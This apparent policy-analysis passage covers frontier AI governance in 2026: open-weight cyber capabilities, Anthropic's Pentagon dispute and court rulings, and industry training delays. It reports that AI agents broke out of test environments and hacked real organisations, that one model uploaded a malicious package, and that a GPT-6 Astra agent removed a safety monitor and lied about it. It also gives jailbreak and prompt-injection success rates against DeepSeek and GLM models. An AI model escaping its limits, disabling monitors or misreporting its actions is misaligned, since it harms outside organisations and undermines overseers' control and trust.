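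The extra work on safeguards seems to have achieved little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. Better safeguards might not have changed much, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can get round them. NIST, the American standards agency, noted this when it assessed GLM-5.2.

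### Why an average lag can mislead

A four-month average is little help in predicting when a particular dangerous ability will become freely available. Four tests of 2026 models show that models with nearly equal overall ability can differ widely in one skill.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General work (Artificial Analysis index) | 53 | 60 | 60 | 61–63 |
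| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | – | – | 84.5% | 83.6–83.8% |
| Exploiting flaws (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 76–78% |
| Steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | – | 28.5 |

The general and GLM-5.3 scores come from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, whose security results come from Z.ai's own tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the source of the network results, a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

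Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was close to the leading models in general work. But it did not gain full control of its target on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so on 20. Anyone who judged its hacking ability by its general score would have badly overestimated it. In the network attack, it averaged 17 steps but completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

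GLM-5.3's general score, by contrast, understated its improvement in security skills. Z.ai made the model by training GLM-5.2 further, including on finding security flaws. The general score rose by 7 points, while the ExploitBench score more than doubled. A developer can therefore close much of the gap in one dangerous skill within a couple of months, even if the average gap barely moves. The lag can also be longer in harmless skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

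The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may have been so uneven because Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's Fable, as an American official had alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about hacking for Kimi K3 to learn. The accusation and the explanation are both unproven. If both are right, restricting an ability keeps customers from using it and rivals from copying it. GLM-5.3's progress shows the limit of that protection, since a developer can train its model to hack without copying anyone.

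### The marginal-risk argument

A developer deciding whether to release a model can estimate its marginal risk, which is how much more harm people would do if it were available. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, the marginal risk is small, and withholding the new one mainly deprives legitimate users. The graduates who copied GPT-2 made a similar argument, as did Anthropic in June 2026, when it said that Fable's safeguards made its risks comparable to those of models already in use.

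The argument holds only if an existing model matches the new one in the dangerous ability itself and has safeguards that are as easy to remove. Kimi K3's general score might have seemed to justify releasing another model without safeguards, even though that model was much better at hacking.

An equivalent model must also be available already. Suppose that a freely available model would lead to ten serious attacks a month, and that a rival will publish an equally capable one in four months. A developer that publishes now would add about 40 attacks, even if its model makes no difference after that. A rival's expected release therefore reduces the benefit of waiting but doesn't eliminate it.

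The argument becomes more dangerous when every developer uses it in turn, which is why Anthropic's first safety framework ruled it out. Suppose each developer may release a model that raises attackers' abilities by no more than 10%. If those abilities start at 100, the first release raises them to 110. The next developer measures from 110 and raises them to 121. After seven releases, attackers' abilities reach 195, nearly double, although no developer broke its rule. If every developer had measured from the original 100, the second release would have broken the rule.

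A fixed starting point also has a drawback. If six rivals have already raised attackers' abilities to 177, a seventh developer that refuses to exceed 110 accepts all the disadvantages of restraint but prevents only one more small increase.

An open release is also harder to reverse than a closed one, as Z.ai acknowledged about GLM-5.3, so it needs a higher standard of proof. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that open models with near-leading cyber skills would probably speed up the threat significantly. The difference in reversibility exists even if, as critics suspect, companies like OpenAI want rules that hold back open rivals.

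After GLM-5.3, the leading companies widened access to their models but kept their checks, although they could have treated it as a reason to stop restricting access. By late November, security teams could apply for advanced abilities on several Claude models, and OpenAI was extending an older security model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to every customer in its programme. Anthropic and OpenAI both still vetted users of their newest models. This is mildly encouraging for voluntary restraint, but restraint was easier than it looks. The newest models were probably more capable than those people could download, so the marginal-risk argument did not yet apply to them, and the companies could still sell safeguarded versions to everyone else.

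### The case for wide access

Restricted access can leave defenders without help when they need it. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company tried to investigate with leading American models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests. Axios reported that it used GLM-5.2 instead. The safeguards could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker planning one. Vetting programmes can solve this for organisations that join in advance, but most victims will not have joined.

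Open weights also allow independent scrutiny, and AISI notes that some safety research, including its own, needs access to them. A hospital or a bank can run an open model without sending its data to the developer, and the developer cannot later change or withdraw the model. These are strong reasons to publish many models, but weaker reasons to publish the most dangerous ones. A developer could let selected researchers examine the weights without letting everyone copy them.

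Open models are also cheaper to use. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 a task for Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Small organisations that could not afford to check their software with a closed model might be able to afford an open one. But open models also make attacks cheaper. One run of the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

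The events of 2026 strengthened the argument about concentrated power the most. Anthropic decided which organisations could use Mythos Preview to protect themselves, and its launch partners included some of the richest companies in the world. Then one government order cut off Fable's users everywhere. Legion, a legal technology start-up, sued the US government, calling the harm to its business "existential", according to Hashim. A company that had built its product on downloaded weights would not have faced that threat. Supporters of restriction have to explain who should choose the users and what people can do if they are unfairly refused.

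Openness is also a norm that competition can weaken. Meta was once its best-known defender among the large American companies. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that publishing the weights of its Llama models was good for the company and for the world, and noted that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it published. In April 2026 Meta released Llama's successor, Muse Spark, without open weights. In August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg called for the United States to lower its barriers to open models.

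Meta therefore moved from publishing its main models to choosing which ones to publish. Zuckerberg's stated concern was safety, but competition is also a plausible reason, since a company that gives away its best model gives it to its rivals too and finds it harder to charge for access. OpenAI similarly published the weights of one model in August 2025, which scored 141 on Epoch's index. Two days later it released GPT-5, which scored 150, but kept the weights private. Even Alibaba, which has published many open models, offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service.

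Z.ai and Moonshot, which were still trying to catch up, continued to release their flagship models openly. A developer that is behind has less to lose by giving its model away, because fewer customers would pay the leaders' prices for it. Companies that can charge those prices have more reason to keep their models closed, even if they once argued that everyone should have a copy.

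## Do less constrained developers gain by it?

Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. It also had the highest score in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Its restraint hasn't stopped customers from buying. But a company that holds back could still lose particular customers, investors' money, staff, or the months in which its newest model would have been ahead of its competitors'.

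### Safety grades and sales

More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 in the previous year. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment analyst's note, puts the company's share of the business market for AI coding at 54%. OpenAI, second in the index, earned about $13 billion in 2025, nearly three times Anthropic's $4.6 billion. xAI and Mistral, which both failed, sell far less AI to businesses. Google and Meta rank between these two pairs on safety, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so their total revenue is a poor measure of demand for their models.

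Companies with better grades therefore tend to sell more, at least among those that earn most of their income from AI. This doesn't show that customers pay for safety, because a company with a large income can afford more testers and longer reports, so higher sales may lead to better grades. Good researchers may also build popular models and insist on careful testing, which would raise both sales and grades without either causing the other.

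Changes over time are a better test, and they show little connection between grades and commercial success. Anthropic's grade was C+ in both December 2025 and summer 2026, while its revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, yet thezvi acknowledges in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and other rivals in the third quarter. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% that quarter, to $16.8 billion, after more than doubling the quarter before. The blogger blames several unpopular Claude models, problems with data retention on Fable, and the quality of OpenAI's Astra, while others blame the season.

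If the blogger is right, many buyers respond to a better model within months. PitchBook argues instead that a lead on benchmarks fades quickly, but that large customers are slow to leave because they build Claude deeply into their software. Both can be true if existing customers stay while new spending goes to whichever model is best. A developer that delays a release would then see its growth slow before its revenue fell.

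Business customers care about some kinds of safety. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst calls safety central to Anthropic's brand and warns that failures by its AI agents could damage companies' trust. A bank has good reason to pay for an agent that won't delete its records, but less reason to pay for tests of whether the model could help a stranger make a biological weapon.

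eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the index's scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use, so a buyer who wanted a reliable agent couldn't simply choose the company with the best grade. Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclose more than others, perhaps because business customers ask for documents. Among open-weight models, though, thorough model cards had almost no connection with popularity.

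### The contract Anthropic gave up

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. They prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

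That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either prohibition, because it couldn't see the military's prompts or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The dispute was therefore about what the Pentagon would promise in a contract.

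The Pentagon cited Anthropic's competitors when it pressed the company to supply Claude without restrictions. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic's leaders that he had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised concerns like theirs. He gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he said, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or might use emergency powers to compel it to comply.

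Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. Within days, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the health department began dropping Claude.

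OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the break. In January Hegseth had ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and included a principle of human responsibility for the use of force. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". If he was right, OpenAI won the work by accepting less restraint. Altman's account implies instead that the Pentagon granted OpenAI something close to what it had refused Anthropic, in which case the tone of the dispute may have mattered as much as the terms.

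Earlier retreats from limits on military use had weakened Anthropic's position. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence work. By the time Anthropic tried to keep two narrow limits, the Pentagon had several willing suppliers. The institute's reviewers didn't regard Anthropic as especially restrained on military work, and criticised it for "questionable military engagements".

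### Two courts, two answers

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the wider ban. In April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in wartime procurement. According to Thubron, in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*, defence contractors had to certify that they did not use Claude in military work, but other agencies could use it.

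The final rulings also conflicted. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains how the appeals court reached its decision.

| Question | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk? | No, the law concerns sabotage by an adversary | Yes, this law requires no finding of malice |
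| Did the government punish Anthropic for its public statements? | Yes | No, it acted because negotiations had failed |
| Should Anthropic have had a hearing first? | Yes | No, the matter was urgent |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |

The California ruling gives developers some protection when they explain a refusal in public. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic. The Washington ruling offers much less protection because it treats a developer's influence over its own model as a possible security risk. Every developer trains its own models, so the government could apply this reasoning to any company whose terms it disliked.

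Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

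### What the refusal cost

The contract itself was small for Anthropic. It was worth at most $100 million a year over two years, or 0.3% of the $35 billion that the company earned in the 12 months to September 2026. A start-up with annual revenue of $200 million would have lost up to half of it by making the same refusal.

The designation threatened far more than the contract. Anthropic presented evidence to the appeals court that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A loss of $2 billion would be about 6% of the same year's revenue. Anthropic was asking for emergency relief, so it had reason to stress the danger. It was more cautious in its prospectus for investors, where it warned that it "may experience material revenue losses" (Reuters, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

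Anthropic could still lose business over its refusal. After the September ruling, companies that work for the government may have to find out where they use Claude in that work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that it is unclear how far this extends to a contractor's ordinary office work. A cautious contractor might drop Claude altogether to avoid the question. Anthropic has grown rapidly, but it might have grown faster without the designation, so its growth can't show that it lost little revenue by refusing.

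The Pentagon also found it hard to do without Anthropic. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei on 4 March that "we are very close here", a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation. The military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). News reports in April described the National Security Agency and NASA starting to use Mythos. A developer can refuse more government demands when the government badly wants its model than when the model is easy to replace.

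By 20 November Michael was saying that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". He complained that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader restriction than the two prohibitions in the court record. If his description is accurate, either the terms had changed or the two sides read them differently.

Anthropic still attracted investors after disclosing its dispute with the Pentagon. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market debut so far, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Its shares closed 17% above the offer price, but lost much of that gain before trading opened the next day. The prospectus disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. The company's growth probably attracted investors more than its caution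 did, but the caution did not deter them.

Shareholders also had little power to object. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust will generally choose most of the board. Shareholders who wanted Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms could sell their shares but could not outvote the founders. A company with a more common structure might find it harder to sustain the same refusal.

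There is also little sign that the refusal lost Anthropic support among the people it might want to hire. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, even though their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. Four technology trade associations filed another. But few of these supporters had to give up anything, and OpenAI kept its agreement.

### When laxity met a penalty

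xAI's lack of a model card for Grok 4 drew criticism from researchers in July 2025. A misuse of Grok six months later drew a much stronger response. Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X were using Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared nearly naked.

In January, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission each opened an investigation into X. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the Commission up to 6%. X first limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers, then said it would stop the tool from putting real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within about a month.

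Governments acted because the harm was public and had identifiable victims. They could see the images and didn't need to know what tests xAI had run. A missing biological weapons test is potentially more serious, but regulators have no comparable harm to cite until someone misuses the model. The Grok case is therefore good evidence that visible harm can bring a quick penalty, but poor evidence that governments or customers will punish a developer for withholding its test results.

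The scandal also didn't stop Anthropic, the best-graded developer, from doing business with Grok's maker, now called SpaceXAI. Between May and October 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity. Anthropic was buying access to chips, so the deal doesn't show what it thinks of Grok. But a less constrained developer can evidently lose standing over its model and still earn a great deal from its data centres, even from a more careful rival.

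Several governments restricted DeepSeek soon after it became famous. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Australia banned its products from government devices in February. South Korea suspended new downloads of its app the same month, then allowed them again in April. These governments were mainly worried about personal data and national security, so their actions were not a penalty for failing to publish a safety framework.

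In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. The centre had an interest in the result because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American technology abroad, but the gap is too wide for a small bias in the tests to explain.

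The centre also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, despite the bans. A government can remove an app from its own phones, but people elsewhere can still download the weights. Many can add their own safeguards, or don't need any for their work, so weak safeguards may drive few users away. That doesn't mean weak safeguards attract users, since people had other reasons to choose DeepSeek, including a capable model they could run for free.

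### How unconstrained are Chinese developers?

Chinese developers face legal duties that American ones don't, even though companies that want to loosen their promises often point to China. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China have had to use lawfully obtained training data and keep prohibited content out of their models' answers. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm with the government. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content.

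Much of this law protects the state's control over information. It doesn't require developers to publish tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. The 2023 rules also exempt products that aren't offered to the public in China. A Chinese chatbot's political answers can thus be closely checked at home, while people abroad download the model's weights with little information about its more dangerous abilities.

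The Future of Life Institute's reviewers attributed the ratings of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai largely to Chinese regulation, "rather than independent safety leadership", and called it "complete passivity" to leave advanced risks to government guidance. They also found some voluntary effort. Z.ai had built some safety research into its products and could respond to incidents, and Alibaba had safety staff in both its model team and a separate security team.

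Chinese developers vary in how open and careful they are. DeepSeek has disclosed more than Google or OpenAI about how it builds its models, and Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to work on its safeguards. Only one of the three failing grades in mid-2026 went to a Chinese company, and another went to xAI. An American developer that wanted to justify departing from voluntary norms by pointing to a careless competitor could find one in the United States.

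Chinese models pose an uneven commercial threat. Their weights are free to download, they trail the frontier by only a few months, and some American companies already use them, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the attack on its systems. But a download earns the developer nothing directly. PitchBook argues that open-weight models narrow the gap on benchmarks without matching the support and the links to other software that keep large customers paying. If so, a closed developer could spend longer on safety tests without losing most of those customers to a free model, though it might still lose them to a competitor such as OpenAI or Google.

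### Which norms cost the most?

Publishing a system card is a small burden. Anthropic and OpenAI have published more safety results than their competitors while becoming the two largest sellers of AI models, so disclosure can't have been a serious handicap. Letting outsiders inspect a company's work is a somewhat larger burden, since they need access to confidential systems. According to thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus shows that it will admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company, even if its competitors don't, but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

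How much business a developer loses by refusing a use depends on who wants it. Most customers who are denied help with hacking can only take their own business elsewhere. The Pentagon could also turn other customers away from Anthropic, and a court allowed it to. Two narrow prohibitions could therefore cost Anthropic more than any report it has published.

Waiting is the norm that most weakens a developer's competitive position. Anthropic's third quarter suggests that growth can slow quickly when competitors have better models, and a pause of several months would give them that advantage. According to thezvi, Anthropic also plans to use its models to speed up the development of their successors, and says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A promise to hold back that research would therefore restrict what Anthropic considers the core of its business.

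Long contracts for computing power make waiting even more expensive. Anthropic has agreed to spend $252 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. Spread evenly over ten years, those payments would come to $2.1 billion a month, whether or not Anthropic was training a new model. It could reduce the waste by using some of the idle machines to serve customers of its existing models.

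In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. At the end of June 2026 it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover those payments for more than five years even if it earned nothing. It could therefore survive a six-month pause without running out of money, but its competitors could use that time to win the customers it had expected to gain.

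## Can restraint return after it has weakened?

The two largest sellers of AI models both chose to delay new models in the second half of 2026. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and held back a new one. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Nine months earlier, it had rewritten its pause commitment so that it would rarely have to pause alone. Both decisions followed a summer in which AI agents, models that use tools and act on their own, broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

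### Break-ins during tests

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by having it attack practice targets. Several of these tests turned out to have a route to the real internet, and the models used it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main cases and when they became public.

| Made public | Developer | What the agents did | How it came out |
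|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a flaw nobody had known about | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI traced it to its own models a week later |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Hacked three organisations | Staff found the attacks by going through 141,000 test runs |
| 5 August | Meta | Hacked a company during a test run by Irregular, a security start-up | Meta reported it and blamed a misconfiguration |
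| 18 September | Google | Hacked three companies in May, by guessing or finding passwords | Google disclosed it after the Wall Street Journal asked |
| 28 September | Uncertain, possibly OpenAI | Tried to hack a Canadian government website | Transluce, a research lab, described the attempts |

Anthropic is the only developer in the table known to have found the problem by searching its own records. It declined to name the three organisations. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 also uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which Python programmers download code.

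Anthropic and Meta both came forward within 15 days of OpenAI. One company's candour may have made it easier for the next to follow, or made being found out later more damaging. Google disclosed its break-ins about four months after they happened, and only when a newspaper asked. Its delay suggests that the example of other companies isn't enough to make a company disclose something it can expect to keep private.

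The counts are weak evidence of whose models are most dangerous, because a developer that runs few hacking tests, or never reads the logs, will have nothing to report. OpenAI kept reporting after the summer. In October it said that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

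None of the intrusions had done significant damage by the end of November, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA*. But they differed from most dangers in safety frameworks, which concern what outsiders might someday do with a model. In these cases, the developers' own systems had attacked real organisations on known dates, and the developers were plainly responsible.

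### OpenAI's pauses and Amodei's appeal

OpenAI responded first. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, it had described a two-week pause in training and tighter security controls by 18 August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. At the end of that month, after its researchers raised concerns, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra and said it had to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour.

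These pauses are closer than anything else in 2026 to what the early safety frameworks promised, because a company saw its models do things it had not permitted and stopped. They also show the limits of such a stop. OpenAI still had new products to sell, since it had released GPT-6 Astra that September and launched GPT-6 Cyber in November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* later said that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" but did not give the size of the cost or say how long the pause lasted.

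On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the whole industry to slow down. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

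Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, and that Altman went further by promising to admit evaluators too. President Trump refused to back a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagreed. In China, the state-run *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

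Rivals matched the easiest step, admitting evaluators, within weeks, but the two governments whose help the other steps required rejected them. This roughly fits the assurance game. A company can admit evaluators first because it loses little if its rivals don't follow, but it loses a great deal if it slows down alone. Words of support from Musk and Hassabis gave Anthropic little reason to be confident that its rivals would slow down too.

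In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how one company's restraint can spread through recruiting. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have named a practice, he writes, those companies take more interest in it. He concedes that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may cite Anthropic's safety practices because they want to fit in there, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about those practices.

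### What the evaluators can see

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work inside the company. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval, and Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture.

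METR is also allowed to tell readers what kind of material Anthropic removed and to say whether it thinks the removal was justified. No other evaluator has this much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes two lower tiers, one for evaluators that can publish freely but see less, and another for groups such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, which need Anthropic's permission to publish.

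Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks the comparison counts against the company because banks get whole teams of examiners, backed by decades of established procedure. Six people can read only a fraction of what a frontier developer produces. John Strand, another specialist quoted in the article, calls the access exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

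METR can now catch things that no outsider could have caught a year earlier, but if it finds nothing, that will mean little until its team is much larger. OpenAI had promised something similar by mid-October. At the end of November, Thezvi judged that neither company was giving evaluators everything an employee would see, because both have trade secrets to protect.

### What Anthropic postponed

Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, before a developer shapes the model's behaviour. On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining would begin in January instead, a delay of at least six weeks, and that he would extend the delay if progress on safety was unsatisfactory by then. He said no incident had prompted the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety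 concerns* (2026).

Anthropic wanted the time to protect the new model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, or how closely its behaviour follows human intentions. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to such work, mainly from the teams that make its models more capable, and was moving more than 100 others. Mathur adds in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

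How much a six-week delay matters depends on the size of Anthropic's lead. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and lead their Chinese competitors by six to 12 months at most. On his figures, the delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. If the lead were four months, Epoch AI's average gap between open-weight and closed models, the delay would use up more than a third of it. But Anthropic continued smaller experiments, which Amodei said in a footnote would recover some of the lost time, though not most of it, according to the Russian magazine Profile.

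Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor with no human involved. It gives researchers time to study each model before it influences the next. Models that Anthropic considers safe for internal use can still do security and safety research during the wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

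Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Suppose Anthropic finishes a new frontier model every six weeks. With a 14-day wait, its researchers could use the newest model for four of those six weeks. With a 60-day wait, they could not use a model until after its successor was finished, and with a 90-day wait, two successors would already exist. They would always be working one or two generations behind the newest model, which no company is likely to accept while its rivals don't have to wait.

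A third measure affects customers directly. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and Amodei wrote that holding models back had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News. But the company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers still had new models to buy throughout the autumn.

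Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Anthropic presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. This restraint is weaker than what the company promised in 2023. Under the old policy, a test result would trigger a pause, which would end once the company met written requirements. Now Anthropic decides when to wait and for how long. Amodei still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. He says the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how it would reach that conclusion.

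### Can anyone check the delay?

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the most detailed sceptical account, argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. The 14-day rule has the same weakness. The company itself decides which research makes models more capable and which makes them safer, although the same experiment can do both.

The best support for the claim is Anthropic's own prospectus of 26 October, which disclosed that the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model "for more than a month" to guard against theft of its weights. Tech Trenches treats this as a sign that the November announcement repackaged old news, but accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The earlier date also makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay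 to please the public after its shares began trading.

METR's embedded team is the obvious candidate to check the rest. It could ask when training began, look for breaches of the waiting period, and publish what it found. Nobody has similar access to most of Anthropic's rivals, so even if its own delay were well verified, Anthropic could only guess what the others were doing.

### A common scale for stopping

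OpenAI complained of the same problem. In their essay of 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they increasingly made important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Eight days earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed as a remedy that developers agree on limits to how capable their models could become, and not cross them until they had better ways to monitor what the models do.

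Pachocki suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. Assuming this is the natural logarithm, it is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A score of L then means the model typically gave that token a probability of e^(−L). The scores below come from The Vanguard USA's account of his post, and the probabilities are calculated from them using this formula.

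| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematical problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

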